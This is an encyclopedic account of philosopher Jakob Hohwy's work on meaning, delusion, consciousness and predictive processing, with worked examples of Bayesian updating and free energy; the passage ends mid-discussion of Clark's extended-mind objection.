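# Jakob Hohwy: philosopher of mind and predictive processing at Monash University

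## Education and early work on meaning, delusion and consciousness, to 2007

Jakob Hohwy is a philosopher of mind at Monash University in Melbourne, where he directs the Monash Centre for Consciousness and Contemplative Studies (M3CS). Philosophers and neuroscientists read him mainly for his work on predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives and acts by predicting its sensory input and reducing the errors in its predictions. He explained the theory for philosophers in *The Predictive Mind* (2013) and built a laboratory inside a philosophy department to test parts of the theory.

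### Predictive processing

The brain has no direct access to the things around it, only signals from the eyes, ears and skin, and many different causes can produce the same signal. For example, a small shape on the retina may come from a small object nearby or a large one far off. In the 1860s Hermann von Helmholtz suggested that perceivers resolve this ambiguity by unconscious inference, and predictive processing is a later, more mathematical version of his idea. According to the theory, the brain has a generative model, which represents how hidden causes in the world and the body produce sensory input. The brain uses this model to predict its next input, and the difference between the predicted and actual input is the prediction error. In *Delusions, illusions, and inference under uncertainty*, Hohwy (2013) summarizes approaches of this kind as the view that people perceive and believe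 whatever best combines a fit with the evidence and a high prior probability, given how much uncertainty they expect.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that someone walking down a foggy street expects, from memory, to find the next lamp post 20 metres ahead, while her eyes suggest 26. The prediction error is 6 metres. How far she should revise her estimate depends on precision, the estimated reliability of a signal, which is the inverse of its variance:

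new estimate = prior estimate + [signal precision ÷ (signal precision + prior precision)] × prediction error

In fog, her memory may be three times as precise as her sight. The error gets a weight of one quarter, and her estimate moves by 1.5 metres, to 21.5. On a clear day in a street she barely knows, her sight might be three times as precise as her memory. The error gets a weight of three quarters, and her estimate moves to 24.5. She perceives different distances in the two cases, even though the expectation and signal are the same.

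If she looks again in the fog and gets another 26, the estimate moves less than the first time. The new prior of 21.5 already includes the first look, so if the two looks err independently, it has four units of precision against the signal's one. The remaining error of 4.5 metres therefore gets a weight of one fifth, which brings her to 22.4. In the full theory, many such updates run at once in a hierarchy, where each level predicts the activity of the level below. The brain also has to estimate the precisions and can get them wrong, for example by overestimating the precision of its input and so treating noise as information.

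The walker can also act to reduce her uncertainty, for example by stepping closer to the lamp post to get a more precise signal. Active inference extends the theory to action. An agent selects the actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty and bring about observations that are probable under its model. On this account, the walker puts out a hand to lean on the lamp post by predicting the feel of cold metal and moving until the prediction comes true.

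Predictive processing began with other researchers. The psychologist Richard Gregory described perceptions as hypotheses in 1980, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston published a predictive theory of cortical responses in 2005. Hohwy came to the theory after several years of work on other problems.

### From Aarhus to Melbourne

Hohwy took his first degree in Aarhus, Denmark, and an M.Phil. at St Andrews in Scotland. He received his PhD from the Australian National University's Research School of Social Sciences in 1999. He returned to Aarhus as a lecturer in 2000 and moved to Monash in 2006 as a lecturer in philosophy of mind, according to the biography in his *The Search for Neural Correlates of Consciousness* (2007). He also holds a Dr. Phil. from Aarhus, a Danish higher doctorate above the PhD, which Brains' *Introducing Jakob Hohwy* mentions without a date.

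His publication list at Monash University has twenty papers from 1997 to 2007. The first appeared two years before his PhD, and most of those from the next few years concern truth, meaning and self-knowledge. His first paper on psychiatry, about schizophrenia, appeared in 2000. From 2004, when he published five papers, he wrote mainly about consciousness and neuroscience.

### What makes a word mean what it does

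The papers on meaning belong to a debate that Saul Kripke opened with *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke asked what fact about a speaker makes it true that she means addition by "plus". She has added only finitely many numbers. If all of them were below 57, her answers fit addition and "quus" equally well. Quus is a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise yields 5.

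Kripke rejected the natural reply that she means addition because she is disposed to answer with the sum of any two numbers. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, so she has no such disposition for them, though they still have a sum. People are also disposed to make mistakes. And a disposition is only a fact about what she will answer, while meaning determines what she ought to answer. In *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, Guardo takes this last objection to be Kripke's main one and complains that neither Kripke nor his followers fully spelled it out.

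Hohwy (2003), in *A Reductio of Kripke-Wittgenstein's Objections to Dispositionalism about Meaning*, argued that if the objections were sound, they would also stop dispositions from making it true that a cup is fragile or that a person is brave. Since fragility and bravery are textbook dispositions, the objections must be mistaken. A cup breaks at most once and survives a fall in thick wrapping, and a brave person may lose her nerve on a bad day, but nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about whether the cup is fragile or the person brave.

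The parallel seems stronger for the objections about finitude and error than for the one about normativity. A speaker who answers "5" has made a mistake, but a cup that survives a fall has not, and a follower of Kripke will insist that this difference is the whole point. Even if the reply answered every objection, it would not settle which of a speaker's many dispositions fix her meaning. Prediction and probability play no part in the argument. Hohwy returned to error in representation much later, in a paper with Alex Kiefer on misrepresentation in generative models, but it would be a stretch to find that paper's answer in the 2003 reply.

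### Delusion and reality testing

Philosophers of rationality have mostly studied the norms of good reasoning, and so have treated irrationality as a breach of those norms. In *Rationality and Schizophrenic Delusion*, Gold and Hohwy (2000) proposed that there are other ways to be irrational and that schizophrenic delusions are a paradigm of irrationality. A later chapter, *Delusional experience*, quotes their term for delusions, "disorders of experience", and classes their approach as non-inferential. On this approach, the patient's experience is delusional from the start, so she does not infer the delusion from an odd experience.

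The 2000 paper is therefore a poor candidate for an early statement of predictive processing, which treats experience itself as the product of inference. The two views are compatible, since a theorist who treats perception as inference can place the fault in both the experience and the inference. But this takes a further step, and the first sign of it is Hohwy's short 2004 paper, "Top-down and bottom-up in delusion formation", which has "predictive coding" among its keywords, according to its entry on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. The paper considers both bottom-up influence, from perception to belief, and top-down influence.

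A year later, Hohwy developed a fuller model with the Danish psychiatrist Raben Rosenberg, in work on delusions of alien control. A patient with such a delusion believes that someone else is moving her limbs. *Unusual experiences, reality testing and delusions of alien control* (Hohwy and Rosenberg 2005) starts from reality testing, the capacity to check whether an unusual experience reflects reality, and distinguishes competence from performance. On this model, a delusion begins when reality testing fails locally, and the patient's belief then develops as a normal response to that failure. Hohwy and Rosenberg used the model to address why patients hold such beliefs tenaciously and cannot dismiss them, why the content is often bizarre, and why the delusion often has little effect on the patient's other beliefs. A local failure fits this last feature well, since a general collapse of reasoning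 would affect those beliefs too.

In 2013 Hohwy explained why testing would fail for this experience in particular by comparing it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Anyone who doubts her eyes can measure the lines with a ruler, but it is hard to think of a similar direct test for the sense of controlling one's own arm. The patient has only indirect evidence, such as the fact that other people do not have experiences like hers.

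The model is close to one that Brendan Maher proposed in 1974, in which delusions arise from normal reasoning about abnormal experience. Max Coltheart and others object that some people have the abnormal experience without forming a delusion, so a second factor, a bias or deficit in reasoning, must also be involved. A local failure of reality testing may just be that second factor under another name. Pacherie, Green and Bayne, in *Phenomenology and delusions*, distinguish "endorsement" models, in which the experience already has the content that someone else is moving the arm, from "explanationist" models, in which the experience is merely strange and the patient adopts the delusion to explain it. Reality testing would involve rejecting the content of an experience in the first kind of model and checking an explanation in the second.

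In 2013, Hohwy listed the 2004 and 2005 papers among inferential, Bayesian approaches to the mind, which weigh evidence against prior probability. The description partly fits, because testing reality means checking a hypothesis against independent evidence, and the 2004 paper's keyword also supports it. But he and Rosenberg summarised their proposal in terms of competence, performance and failed tests, without mentioning priors or precision, and the 2013 argument rests on expected uncertainty. A failed test also explains why a bizarre idea survives but not why anyone had it, and Bayesian vocabulary does not close that gap. Parrott (2019) takes up this problem in *Delusional predictions and explanations*, which examines predictive-processing accounts of delusion, and describes three ways in which people with delusions might generate hypotheses differently.

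### Consciousness as a problem about evidence

Hohwy's best-placed early article, in the *Journal of Philosophy*, is also about evidence. It answers Ned Block's *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002). Block divides the field into deflationists, who analyse consciousness from the armchair in terms of representation, thought or function, and phenomenal realists, who reject any such analysis and hold that consciousness is something real. The harder problem arises for phenomenal realists who also want a naturalistic account. Block's example is Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who functions much as a human does but is physically quite different. One can argue by analogy that other people, monkeys or squid are conscious because they share our physical make-up. That argument does not apply to Data, and Block claims that these realists have no conception of what would give them rational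 grounds to believe that Data is conscious, or that he is not.

In *Evidence, Explanation, and Experience*, Hohwy (2004) objected that this begs the question. He drew on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals do. Block's reasoning seems to require that researchers first establish which facts about Data are evidence of consciousness, and only then start explaining. But in science, the explanation often settles what counts as evidence. A streak in a cloud chamber, for example, counts as evidence of a particle because the particle is the best explanation of the streak. Hohwy argued that a good enough explanation could likewise both validate a reading of the evidence about a creature like Data and lead to the discovery that it is conscious. This theme lasted longer than any other in the early papers. The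 abstract of his March 2026 talk, *Self-evidencing agents*, still treats perception, belief updating and decision-making as abductive, that is, as inference to the best explanation.

The reply shows that Block has not ruled out such a discovery, but it does not supply the explanation, and by 2007 Hohwy was stressing how much was missing. He wrote that researchers could find the internal states that accompany Data's reports of experience and still doubt that those states had anything to do with consciousness. The same holds for human brains. A correlation between brain states and reports bears on consciousness only for someone who already assumes that the creature is conscious.

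In two further papers from 2004, Hohwy and the London neuroscientist Chris Frith applied the argument to laboratory research. "Can neuroscience explain consciousness?" addressed the worry that introspective reports are too subjective to serve as data. Hohwy and Frith answered that scientists can judge the quality of an explanation on independent, methodological grounds, and that a good explanation then supports the interpretation of the reports it draws on.

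Their other paper defends the search for neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest sets of brain events sufficient for particular conscious experiences. Researchers often use binocular rivalry, in which they show a face to one eye and a house to the other. The viewer sees the face and the house alternate every few seconds instead of a blend of the two. Since the stimuli stay constant, changes in brain activity should reflect changes in experience. Frank Tong and colleagues found in 1998 that activity rose in one brain region when viewers saw the face and in another when they saw the house.

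Noë and Thompson (2004) attacked an assumption behind such studies, that for every perceptual experience there is a neural system that suffices for it and has the same content. They called this the matching-content doctrine, and thought that no neural system could have the same content as an experience. A neuron's content, as researchers usually define it, is whatever stimulus makes it respond, but an experience of a face presents the face against a background and from the viewer's own position. Hohwy and Frith answered that this standard is too strict, since under it only another photograph could match a photograph.

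Noë and Thompson (2004), in *Sorting Out the Neural Basis of Consciousness*, called the point fair and accepted that research could reasonably proceed piece by piece, but they doubted that partial matches would be enough. A system that represents a vertical line without the background against which the viewer sees it captures a fragment of the experience, and they asked what could make a scattered collection of fragments sufficient for the whole. They thought that brain activity is necessary for experience but may well not be sufficient.

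In 2007 Hohwy stopped describing the relation between neural content and experience as a match, and cited his paper with Frith for an alternative based on intervention. A falling barometer and low air pressure both precede a storm, but only a change in the pressure changes the weather. Researchers could likewise intervene on a neural system and see whether experience changes with it in a stable way, including when they vary the background conditions. Such a relation does not require the neural content to resemble the experience, so a perfect match is no longer needed. The doubt about whether a neural correlate is sufficient for experience is harder to answer. Hohwy granted that a face region cut out of the brain and kept in a jar would presumably experience nothing, and that patients with damage to the right parietal lobe can show activity in the face region for faces they do not report seeing.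 He distinguished the conditions that trigger an experience from those that enable it, and compared them to the conditions under which a sugar cube dissolves. Someone has to drop the cube in water and the water has to be normal, but nobody thinks the cube has two kinds of solubility. He aimed the analogy at John Searle, who wanted to study the unified conscious field before its contents, but it also partly answers Noë and Thompson, because a correlate can be insufficient on its own and still trigger the experience.

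Hohwy attributed the search's lack of clear results to the absence of a firm theory of how the brain represents anything, let alone of how representations become conscious. He explored a possible theory in two other papers from 2007. "Functional integration and the mind" discussed a general framework based on generative models. "The Sense of Self in the Phenomenology of Agency and Perception" defended the hypothesis that a single system underlies both the experience of acting and the experience of perceiving, and explains core aspects of the sense of being a self. That system was based on generative models and predictive coding, which became central to his later work. It was still unclear why, in binocular rivalry, the brain switches back and forth between two pictures of the world. In 2008 Hohwy, Andreas Roepstorff and Karl Friston proposed an explanation based on predictive coding.

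## The Cognition and Philosophy Lab and The Predictive Mind, 2008 to 2020

### Why the two pictures alternate

Hohwy wrote *Predictive coding explains binocular rivalry* (2008) with Roepstorff and Friston. Roepstorff was an anthropologist at Aarhus, Hohwy's old university, and also worked in a Danish neuroscience centre. Friston was at the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging in London, and the paper is based on his models of the cortex. It presented no new data. Most existing models explained rivalry by inhibition and adaptation: neurons that respond to one eye's image, such as a face, suppress those that respond to the other's, such as a house, then tire, and the house takes over. Hohwy, Roepstorff and Friston accepted that any account needs something of the kind, but they wanted to know why a brain should work like that.

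Their answer starts with why one picture wins. Suppose the left eye receives a face and the right eye a house. The brain can explain this input as a face, as a house or as a blend of the two. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each hypothesis after the input is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is how well it predicts the input. The face hypothesis predicts only what the left eye receives and the house hypothesis only what the right eye receives, so both have a poor likelihood. The blend predicts everything, but it has a tiny prior, because human eyes point at the same spot and the brain has learned that two objects never occupy one place at one time. Some invented numbers show how this works out:

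| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| House | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Blend | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

The face is slightly more probable than the house and more than fifty times as probable as the blend. It also follows that rivalry should stop when the blend is plausible. For example, if one eye sees a face without a mouth and the other sees a mouth, the viewer should see a complete face. This fits an older observation that consistent images tend to fuse.

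But the face cannot stay dominant. Its predictions cancel the signal from the left eye, but the signal from the right eye remains as a large prediction error, because the brain has inhibited the one hypothesis that could explain it. The account differs most clearly here from older models, in which inhibition weakens the incoming signal from the suppressed picture. Hohwy and colleagues pointed out that this would make the dominant picture more secure, and make it harder to explain why perception ever switched.

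They described the switch in terms of free energy, an upper bound on how surprising the input is under the brain's model. In a simplified case, free energy is the sum of the squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision. The brain's state is like a ball rolling downhill in a landscape with two valleys, one for the face and one for the house. The brain has also learned that the world changes, so a hypothesis loses prior probability the longer it stays the same, and the floor of its valley rises. On this view, the function of adaptation is to produce this effect. Random neural activity can also push the state over the ridge between the valleys. Once the brain settles on the house, the face signal is left unexplained, and the process repeats.

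The account fits some odd findings. Willem Levelt reported in 1965 that raising the contrast of one eye's picture mainly shortens the periods in which the other picture dominates. This makes sense if a stronger suppressed picture produces more unexplained error. In a variant from 1928, each eye sees half a face joined to half a house, yet viewers can still see a whole face alternate with a whole house, which would be strange if the eyes themselves were competing. In monkeys, few cells in the early visual cortex follow what the animal reports seeing, but human brain scans show activity there that does follow perception. Hohwy and colleagues also tried to reconcile these results, suggesting that scans mostly pick up predictions arriving from higher areas, whereas an electrode may record from a cell that carries either predictions or errors.

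In 2007, though, two groups had published much simpler models, built from adaptation, inhibition and noise, that reproduced the alternation and Levelt's findings without any high-level hypotheses. The 2008 paper has no simulation. Its advantage is that it explains why the mechanisms exist, but this explanation is more valuable if researchers can check the priors independently of the rivalry they explain. One such test counted against the theory. Tomas Knapen and colleagues made two blurred gratings appear at different depths, so that both could be present at once, but rivalry did not weaken. Hohwy and colleagues replied that such basic stimuli engage only low levels of the hierarchy, and that rivalry between richer figures should weaken. This may be right, but the theory is difficult to refute if its proponents can place a prior at whichever level suits the result.

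*Can hierarchical predictive coding explain binocular rivalry?* (2021) argues that the account cannot explain the role of reward in rivalry, though a modified version might. The 2008 calculation includes priors and likelihoods but no term for how rewarding a picture is to the viewer. A defender could reply that reward works through attention, which the 2008 paper treated as raising the prior of the attended hypothesis, though it acknowledged that this proposal was schematic. Hohwy later gave attention a different role.

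### A laboratory in a philosophy department

Hohwy set up what became the Cognition and Philosophy Lab within Monash's philosophy department. According to *jakob hohwy*, an author's note from the Portobello Bookshop, he wanted to test philosophical ideas with experiments and bring philosophical concerns into the laboratory. By 2013 the lab's name appeared on published papers. That June, doctoral students and early-career researchers from Mainz, Tokyo and three Australian universities met at the lab to discuss their work, according to PhilEvents' *Cognition and Philosophy Lab Workshop*.

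The lab's experimenters included Colin Palmer, Noam Gordon and Bryan Paton, who also worked in psychology at Monash. Peter Enticott, from a psychiatry research centre at the Alfred hospital in Melbourne, collaborated on the autism studies, and the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya collaborated on the brain recordings. They used video goggles, motion trackers, questionnaires and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. The Australian Research Council funded Hohwy through a Future Fellowship, a grant for mid-career researchers.

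### Rubber hands and cardboard boxes

In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter touches a visible rubber hand and the participant's own hidden hand at the same moment, and the participant starts to feel the touch on the rubber hand. In *Explaining Away the Body* (2010), Hohwy and Paton used goggles to show participants a foreign arm exactly where they felt their own arm to be. Thirteen people rated, from −3 to +3, whether the touch seemed to come from the finger they saw and to land on the arm they saw. The average rating was 1.04 when the seen and felt taps coincided and −2.50 when they were half a second to a second apart. The illusion also lasted through pauses of up to a minute without touch.

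The experimenters then showed eleven new participants the visible finger rising about five centimetres above the rubber hand and moving there while the taps on the real arm continued. For another ten, they switched the view from the rubber hand to a white cardboard box. The illusion persisted with synchronous taps, for which ratings across the two groups averaged 1.03, compared with −2.06 for asynchronous taps. People who felt the raised finger touch them offered explanations such as "It's telekinetic" and "There is an invisible extension on the finger". When nine other people saw only the box from the start, synchrony made no significant difference.

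Hohwy and Paton took this to mean that the brain had explained away its usual model of the body. Once the brain accepts that the touch is on the rubber hand, the old model becomes less probable, and the brain uses the new one to interpret the next odd input. The order of events should therefore matter, as it seems to have done with the box. But nine people are too few to establish that an effect is absent, and the paper does not directly compare them with the ten who saw the rubber hand first. Its statistics for the first experiment also imply more participants than the thirteen it lists. The only physical measure, arm temperature, provided weak evidence. The real arm was 0.13 degrees cooler during synchronous touch, which is significant only on a one-tailed test, and the stranger conditions produced no temperature difference.

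Another possible explanation is that some neurons respond both to touch on the hand and to things seen within about 30 centimetres of it, so a finger hovering nearby might activate them without any inference about causes. Hohwy and Paton thought such cells might contribute but could not explain why the timing of the taps mattered so much or why participants talked about hidden causes. They suggested moving the finger further away as a test. Their results show that a few minutes of experience can change how people interpret touch, but the experiments did not measure a prediction or a prediction error. Participants did not believe their own supernatural explanations, perhaps because they knew they could take the goggles off. This fits Hohwy's earlier idea that delusions involve a failure of reality testing.

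### Autistic traits and expected precision

The next studies tested whether people differ in how they weigh such evidence. *The rubber hand illusion reveals proprioceptive and sensorimotor differences* (Paton, Hohwy and Enticott, 2012) compared 17 people with a diagnosis of autism or Asperger's disorder with 17 controls. Both groups agreed more with statements describing the illusion when the touches coincided, though the averages of 34 and 27 on a 100-point scale suggest a mild effect. The groups differed in proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. When the real hand was hidden 28 centimetres from the rubber one, controls judged it to be 3.7 centimetres closer to the rubber hand than it was, while autistic participants judged it to be 1.6 centimetres closer.

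This difference may not be due to the illusion, because the judgements shifted just as much when the touches were out of time. Paton and colleagues noted that people's sense of where a hidden hand is may drift towards the middle of the body anyway, and perhaps less so in autism. They suggested that autistic people may have more precise local sensory estimates, which the wider context changes less. For instance, using goggles to line up the two hands strengthened the illusion for controls but had no clear overall effect on the autistic group.

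In *Movement under uncertainty* (2013), Palmer, Paton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 24 adults from the general population, split into two groups of twelve by their scores on a questionnaire about autistic traits. They placed the rubber arm 20, 25 or 30 centimetres from the real one. After synchronous touch, low scorers' sense of their hand's position shifted by 0.9 centimetres at the nearest position and 3.0 at the furthest. High scorers showed no such pattern. When participants then reached for a cylinder, low scorers moved about twice as jerkily after synchronous touch as after asynchronous touch, while high scorers moved much the same after both.

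The proposed explanation concerns expected precision, or how reliable a person expects sensory signals to be. A rubber hand that seems to feel touch is a sign that the senses may currently be unreliable. Someone who takes this into account will trust proprioception less and reach more tentatively, whereas someone who still expects precise signals will reach as usual. This would also explain why autistic people do better at some perceptual tasks and worse at others, since trusting the senses helps with details but can hide a pattern that one sees only by discounting some of the input.

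The movement data are less reliable than this explanation suggests. Controls accelerated less after synchronous touch in 2012, but participants accelerated more in 2013. Palmer and colleagues pointed to their different tracking equipment, which may well be the reason, but the result needs replication because the groups had twelve people each and there were several measures of each reach. The perceptual findings have some outside support from *The rubber hand illusion in children with autism spectrum disorders* (2012), in which autistic children were at first less susceptible than other children but showed the effects after six minutes.

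Later research helps to separate the idea that autistic people have weak priors from the idea that they adjust less when the context changes. Randeniya, Vilares and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced Context Updating but Intact Visual Priors in Autism*, found evidence against weak priors and for reduced adjustment. *Testing predictive coding theories of autism spectrum disorder*, from 2023, reports that autistic participants did not change their beliefs about how changeable their surroundings were when the experiment moved between stable and volatile conditions. That broadly agrees with Palmer's proposal, but some of the effects ran opposite to the predictions of another precision-based theory of autism. Autistic people may therefore differ in precision, but no one yet knows in which direction.

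### Looking for predictions in brain activity

In the rubber hand studies, researchers inferred what the brain predicts from what people said and did. In *Neural markers of predictive coding under perceptual uncertainty* (2017), Gordon, Koenig-Robert and colleagues tried to record predictions interacting with sensory input. Their method, hierarchical frequency tagging, works because a stimulus flickering at a steady rate produces brain activity at the same rate. They varied the contrast of the whole display 10 times a second, which mainly tags early visual areas. They also scrambled pictures so that a recognisable face or house emerged 1.3 times a second while local contrast and brightness stayed constant, which tags areas that recognise objects.

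If the brain merely added the two signals, EEG would show activity at 10 Hz, at 1.3 Hz and at multiples of each. If one signal changes the effect of the other, new frequencies appear. Multiplication is the simplest case:

cos(a) × cos(b) = ½ cos(a − b) + ½ cos(a + b)

Activity at 8.7 Hz (10 − 1.3) or 11.3 Hz (10 + 1.3) is therefore a sign that the two signals have interacted.

Participants watched 56 films of 50 seconds each and counted the faces or the houses. In some films the two pictures were about equally common, and in others nearly every picture was the same, so viewers could be much more certain of what would come next. Gordon and colleagues analysed data from 17 of the 27 participants, excluding five for inaccurate counting and five for noisy recordings. As certainty rose, the 10 Hz signal did not change significantly, the 1.3 Hz signal weakened, and the signal grew stronger at three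 of the four combined frequencies they examined. The combined signals were distributed across the scalp more like the 10 Hz signal than the 1.3 Hz one, as one would expect if predictions travel down to early visual areas and meet the input there.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that combined frequencies can arise in any nonlinear system, including a network that only passes signals forward. They argued that such a network would need some extra mechanism sensitive to probability to make the signals change as certainty changed. Repetition could be part of that mechanism, since a film with nearly all faces also repeats the face more often. The interpretation is also rather flexible, because the weaker signal is taken as a sign of a smaller weight on prediction errors and the stronger one as a sign of a better fit between prediction and input. Independent measures of precision would help.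 For example, higher precision should also make a neural response faster, which researchers can test.

Gordon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2019) addressed the repetition problem in a follow-up, *Expectation and attention increase the integration of top-down and bottom-up signals*. They showed 15 people the same sequences of faces and houses in two tasks. In one, participants had memorised the sequence and watched for a violation, so they could predict the pictures. In the other, they watched for repeated pictures, and only three noticed any underlying pattern. Top-down and bottom-up signals interacted more strongly in the first task, even though the sequences were identical. This is better evidence that expectation affects visual processing, though it still does not distinguish predictions from prediction errors.

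### The Predictive Mind

By then Hohwy had argued in *The Predictive Mind* (Oxford University Press, 2013) that the brain has one basic job, to minimise prediction error, and that this explains perception, action and the rest of mental life. This claim was much broader than any of these experiments could test. Many researchers would accept that the brain makes predictions, but the claim that reducing their errors is its only basic job is controversial.

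Hohwy extends the account of rivalry to ordinary seeing and hearing. Low levels of the hierarchy predict small, fast changes, such as the movement of an edge, and higher levels predict slower, more abstract ones, such as a friend crossing the room. The levels constrain each other, so a blurred shape can look like a friend because the viewer expects to meet her there.

Hohwy also used precision to explain attention. Following Friston and Harriet Feldman, he argued that attention is the process by which the brain estimates the precision of prediction errors and gives more weight to those it expects to be reliable. If a flash marks a spot on a screen, the brain expects good information there, gives more weight to errors from that spot, and detects the next target there sooner. A sudden loud noise draws attention because strong signals are usually precise. This account replaced the 2008 suggestion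 that attention raises the prior probability of a hypothesis, and it has the advantage of distinguishing expecting to see something from attending to it.

Hohwy also used expected precision in the book's discussion of mental illness. He approached autism as a case where the brain expects too much precision from the senses, so the person becomes absorbed in detail. He connected delusion with expecting too little, which leaves the person relying on prior beliefs that the evidence should have corrected. The account is simple, perhaps too simple, because a theory that can move precision up or down to fit each condition needs a way to measure it beforehand. The mixed results on autism show how important that measurement is.

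Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017), in *Attention in the predictive mind*, argued that precision explains some attention but not certain kinds of voluntary attention. A task in the 2019 tagging study illustrates the problem. Participants saw a face and a house superimposed, and counted the faces on some trials and the houses on others. When they counted faces, they attended to the face because they had decided to. Neither that decision nor anything else suggested that the face had become a more reliable signal. For Ransom and colleagues, cases of this kind count against the claim that minimising prediction error is all the brain does.

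The philosopher Andy Clark, another leading advocate of predictive processing, replied in the same journal that the theory can treat voluntary attention much as active inference treats voluntary action, as a prediction that the agent then fulfils. An intention to count faces, for example, can be a high-level prediction that one will count them. This prediction raises the precision of face signals and so brings the counting about.

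This reply keeps attention within the theory, but it lets a goal raise the precision of a signal that has not become more reliable. An advocate can plausibly say that looking for faces makes face signals more informative for the task, but precision is the inverse of a signal's variance, which is a different quantity. In 2019, Gordon and colleagues found in the tagging data that attention and expectation affected different measures of how the two signals interact. This supports Hohwy's view that attention and expectation are distinct processes, but it does not show that the brain chose which picture to favour by estimating precision.

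In the book, Hohwy also drew a conclusion about the boundary between the mind and the world, and he defended it at length in an article the following year.

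## Self-evidencing, from the 2014 article to the 2026 book

Hohwy's article *The self-evidencing brain* appeared online in the journal *Noûs* in 2014 and in print in 2016. In it, he assumed that the brain does nothing but minimise prediction error and asked what would follow. He concluded that the mind sits behind a boundary and has to infer everything beyond it, including its own body.

### A footprint in the snow

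Hohwy borrowed the term "self-evidencing" from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who in 1965 called an explanation self-evidencing when the fact it explains is an indispensable part of the only evidence for it. Such explanations are common. Suppose someone sees a footprint in the snow outside her window, and the best explanation she can think of is a burglar. Her evidence for the burglar is the same footprint that the burglar is supposed to explain. Astronomers likewise explain the red shift in a galaxy's light by saying that the galaxy is moving away, and cite the red shift as evidence that it is.

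The circle is usually harmless. It causes trouble only when someone raises a new doubt about the evidence, for example by suggesting that hoaxers made the footprint. The woman cannot answer that a burglar made it, because the footprint was her only reason to believe in a burglar. She needs independent evidence, such as a broken lock.

Hohwy argued that the brain is always in her position. Its model explains its sensory input, and that input is in turn evidence for the model. He also identified the model with the agent, so that an organism gathers evidence for its own existence as long as it keeps predicting its input. This claim has an exact meaning in the mathematics of the free energy principle, Friston's principle that any system that persists can be described as minimising free energy.

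### Working out free energy

One way to write free energy is:

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) || p(s|o)]

Here o is an observation and s is its hidden cause. The first term is the surprise, which increases as the model's probability for the observation decreases. In the second term, q(s) is the current belief about the cause and p(s|o) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o). It is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

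Suppose that the footprint has two possible causes, a burglar and a postman, and that they are equally likely. A burglar would leave a print under the window with a probability of 0.8, and a postman with a probability of 0.2. The probability of the print is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. By Bayes' rule, the woman should now give the burglar a probability of 0.8 and the postman 0.2. If she remains undecided, at 0.5 each, the divergence is:

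0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 0.223

Her free energy is 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916. When she moves to the correct belief, the divergence disappears and free energy falls to 0.693. If she goes too far and becomes certain that it was a burglar, free energy rises back to 0.916, the same as when she was undecided.

Changing her beliefs cannot bring her free energy below 0.693. To get lower, she needs a better model or a different observation. An observation to which her model gives a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.105. Statisticians call this probability, p(o), the evidence for the model, so less surprise means more evidence. Self-evidencing, in the technical sense, means that an agent increases the evidence for its model by reducing its free energy over time, either by changing its beliefs or by acting.

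Free energy is also easier to calculate than surprise. To find the surprise, the brain would have to add up the probability of the observation under every possible cause, and in real life there are far too many. Free energy also equals the average of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s), weighted by the current belief, which the brain can calculate using only that belief and its own model. For the undecided belief, the sum is −0.693 + 1.609, which is 0.916 as before. The brain can therefore try small changes to a belief and keep those that lower the total, without knowing the right answer in advance.

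### Why the mind would stop at the spinal cord

Hohwy's argument for the boundary runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain minimises prediction error, and perception, attention and action all consist in doing this.
2. Minimising prediction error is a form of inference to the best explanation. The brain's model is therefore self-evidencing, and its evidence is the sensory input it explains.
3. The brain has no other evidence. It can check one sense against another, but it cannot step outside the senses altogether.
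4. It must therefore infer the causes of its input, and has no independent way to rule out a hoax. Hohwy called the resulting division an "evidentiary boundary", with the model and its evidence on one side and the hidden causes on the other.
5. The mind is whatever does the inferring. In humans this is the nervous system, which has to model objects, other people and the rest of the body as causes of its input.
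6. So the mind lies inside the boundary.

In Hohwy's account, the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where reflexes carry out the brain's predictions of how the muscles should feel. A person's heartbeat and digestion are outside this boundary, and in principle as hidden from her as a distant galaxy.

He also accepted that the argument leads to scepticism. A brain could not distinguish ordinary life from a deception in which an evil scientist supplied the same input, and Hohwy concluded that anyone who rejects scepticism must also reject Bayesian inference. This conclusion seems too strong, because many philosophers think a person can know there is a tree outside without being able to rule out every possible deception, and their view is compatible with Bayes' rule. To defend the boundary, Hohwy needs only the weaker claim that the brain infers the tree.

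Hohwy treated action as more inference, though some of his opponents hoped it would reconnect the mind with the world. When someone is about to raise her arm, her brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm while her muscles signal that it is hanging down. If the brain corrected the prediction, the arm would never move. Following computational work by Friston's colleagues, Hohwy proposed that the brain expects its current input to become less reliable with time and so gives it less precision. The prediction therefore persists, and reflexes raise the arm to match it.

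If this is right, people should feel sensory input less strongly whenever they act. Hohwy cited the fact that people can hardly tickle themselves. He also cited an experiment he ran with Van Doorn and colleagues (2014), in which participants still could not tickle themselves when an illusion made them feel they had swapped bodies with someone else. The result with the illusion is more informative because other theories of movement also explain why people ordinarily fail to tickle themselves.

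In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017), Hohwy argued that action limits what a deceiving demon can do, though it does not remove the sceptical doubt. To deceive an active agent, the demon has to keep up with everything the agent does.

### Clark and the notebook

Andy Clark accepts most of the theory but rejects the boundary. In 1998 he and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. They argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it is part of his mind.

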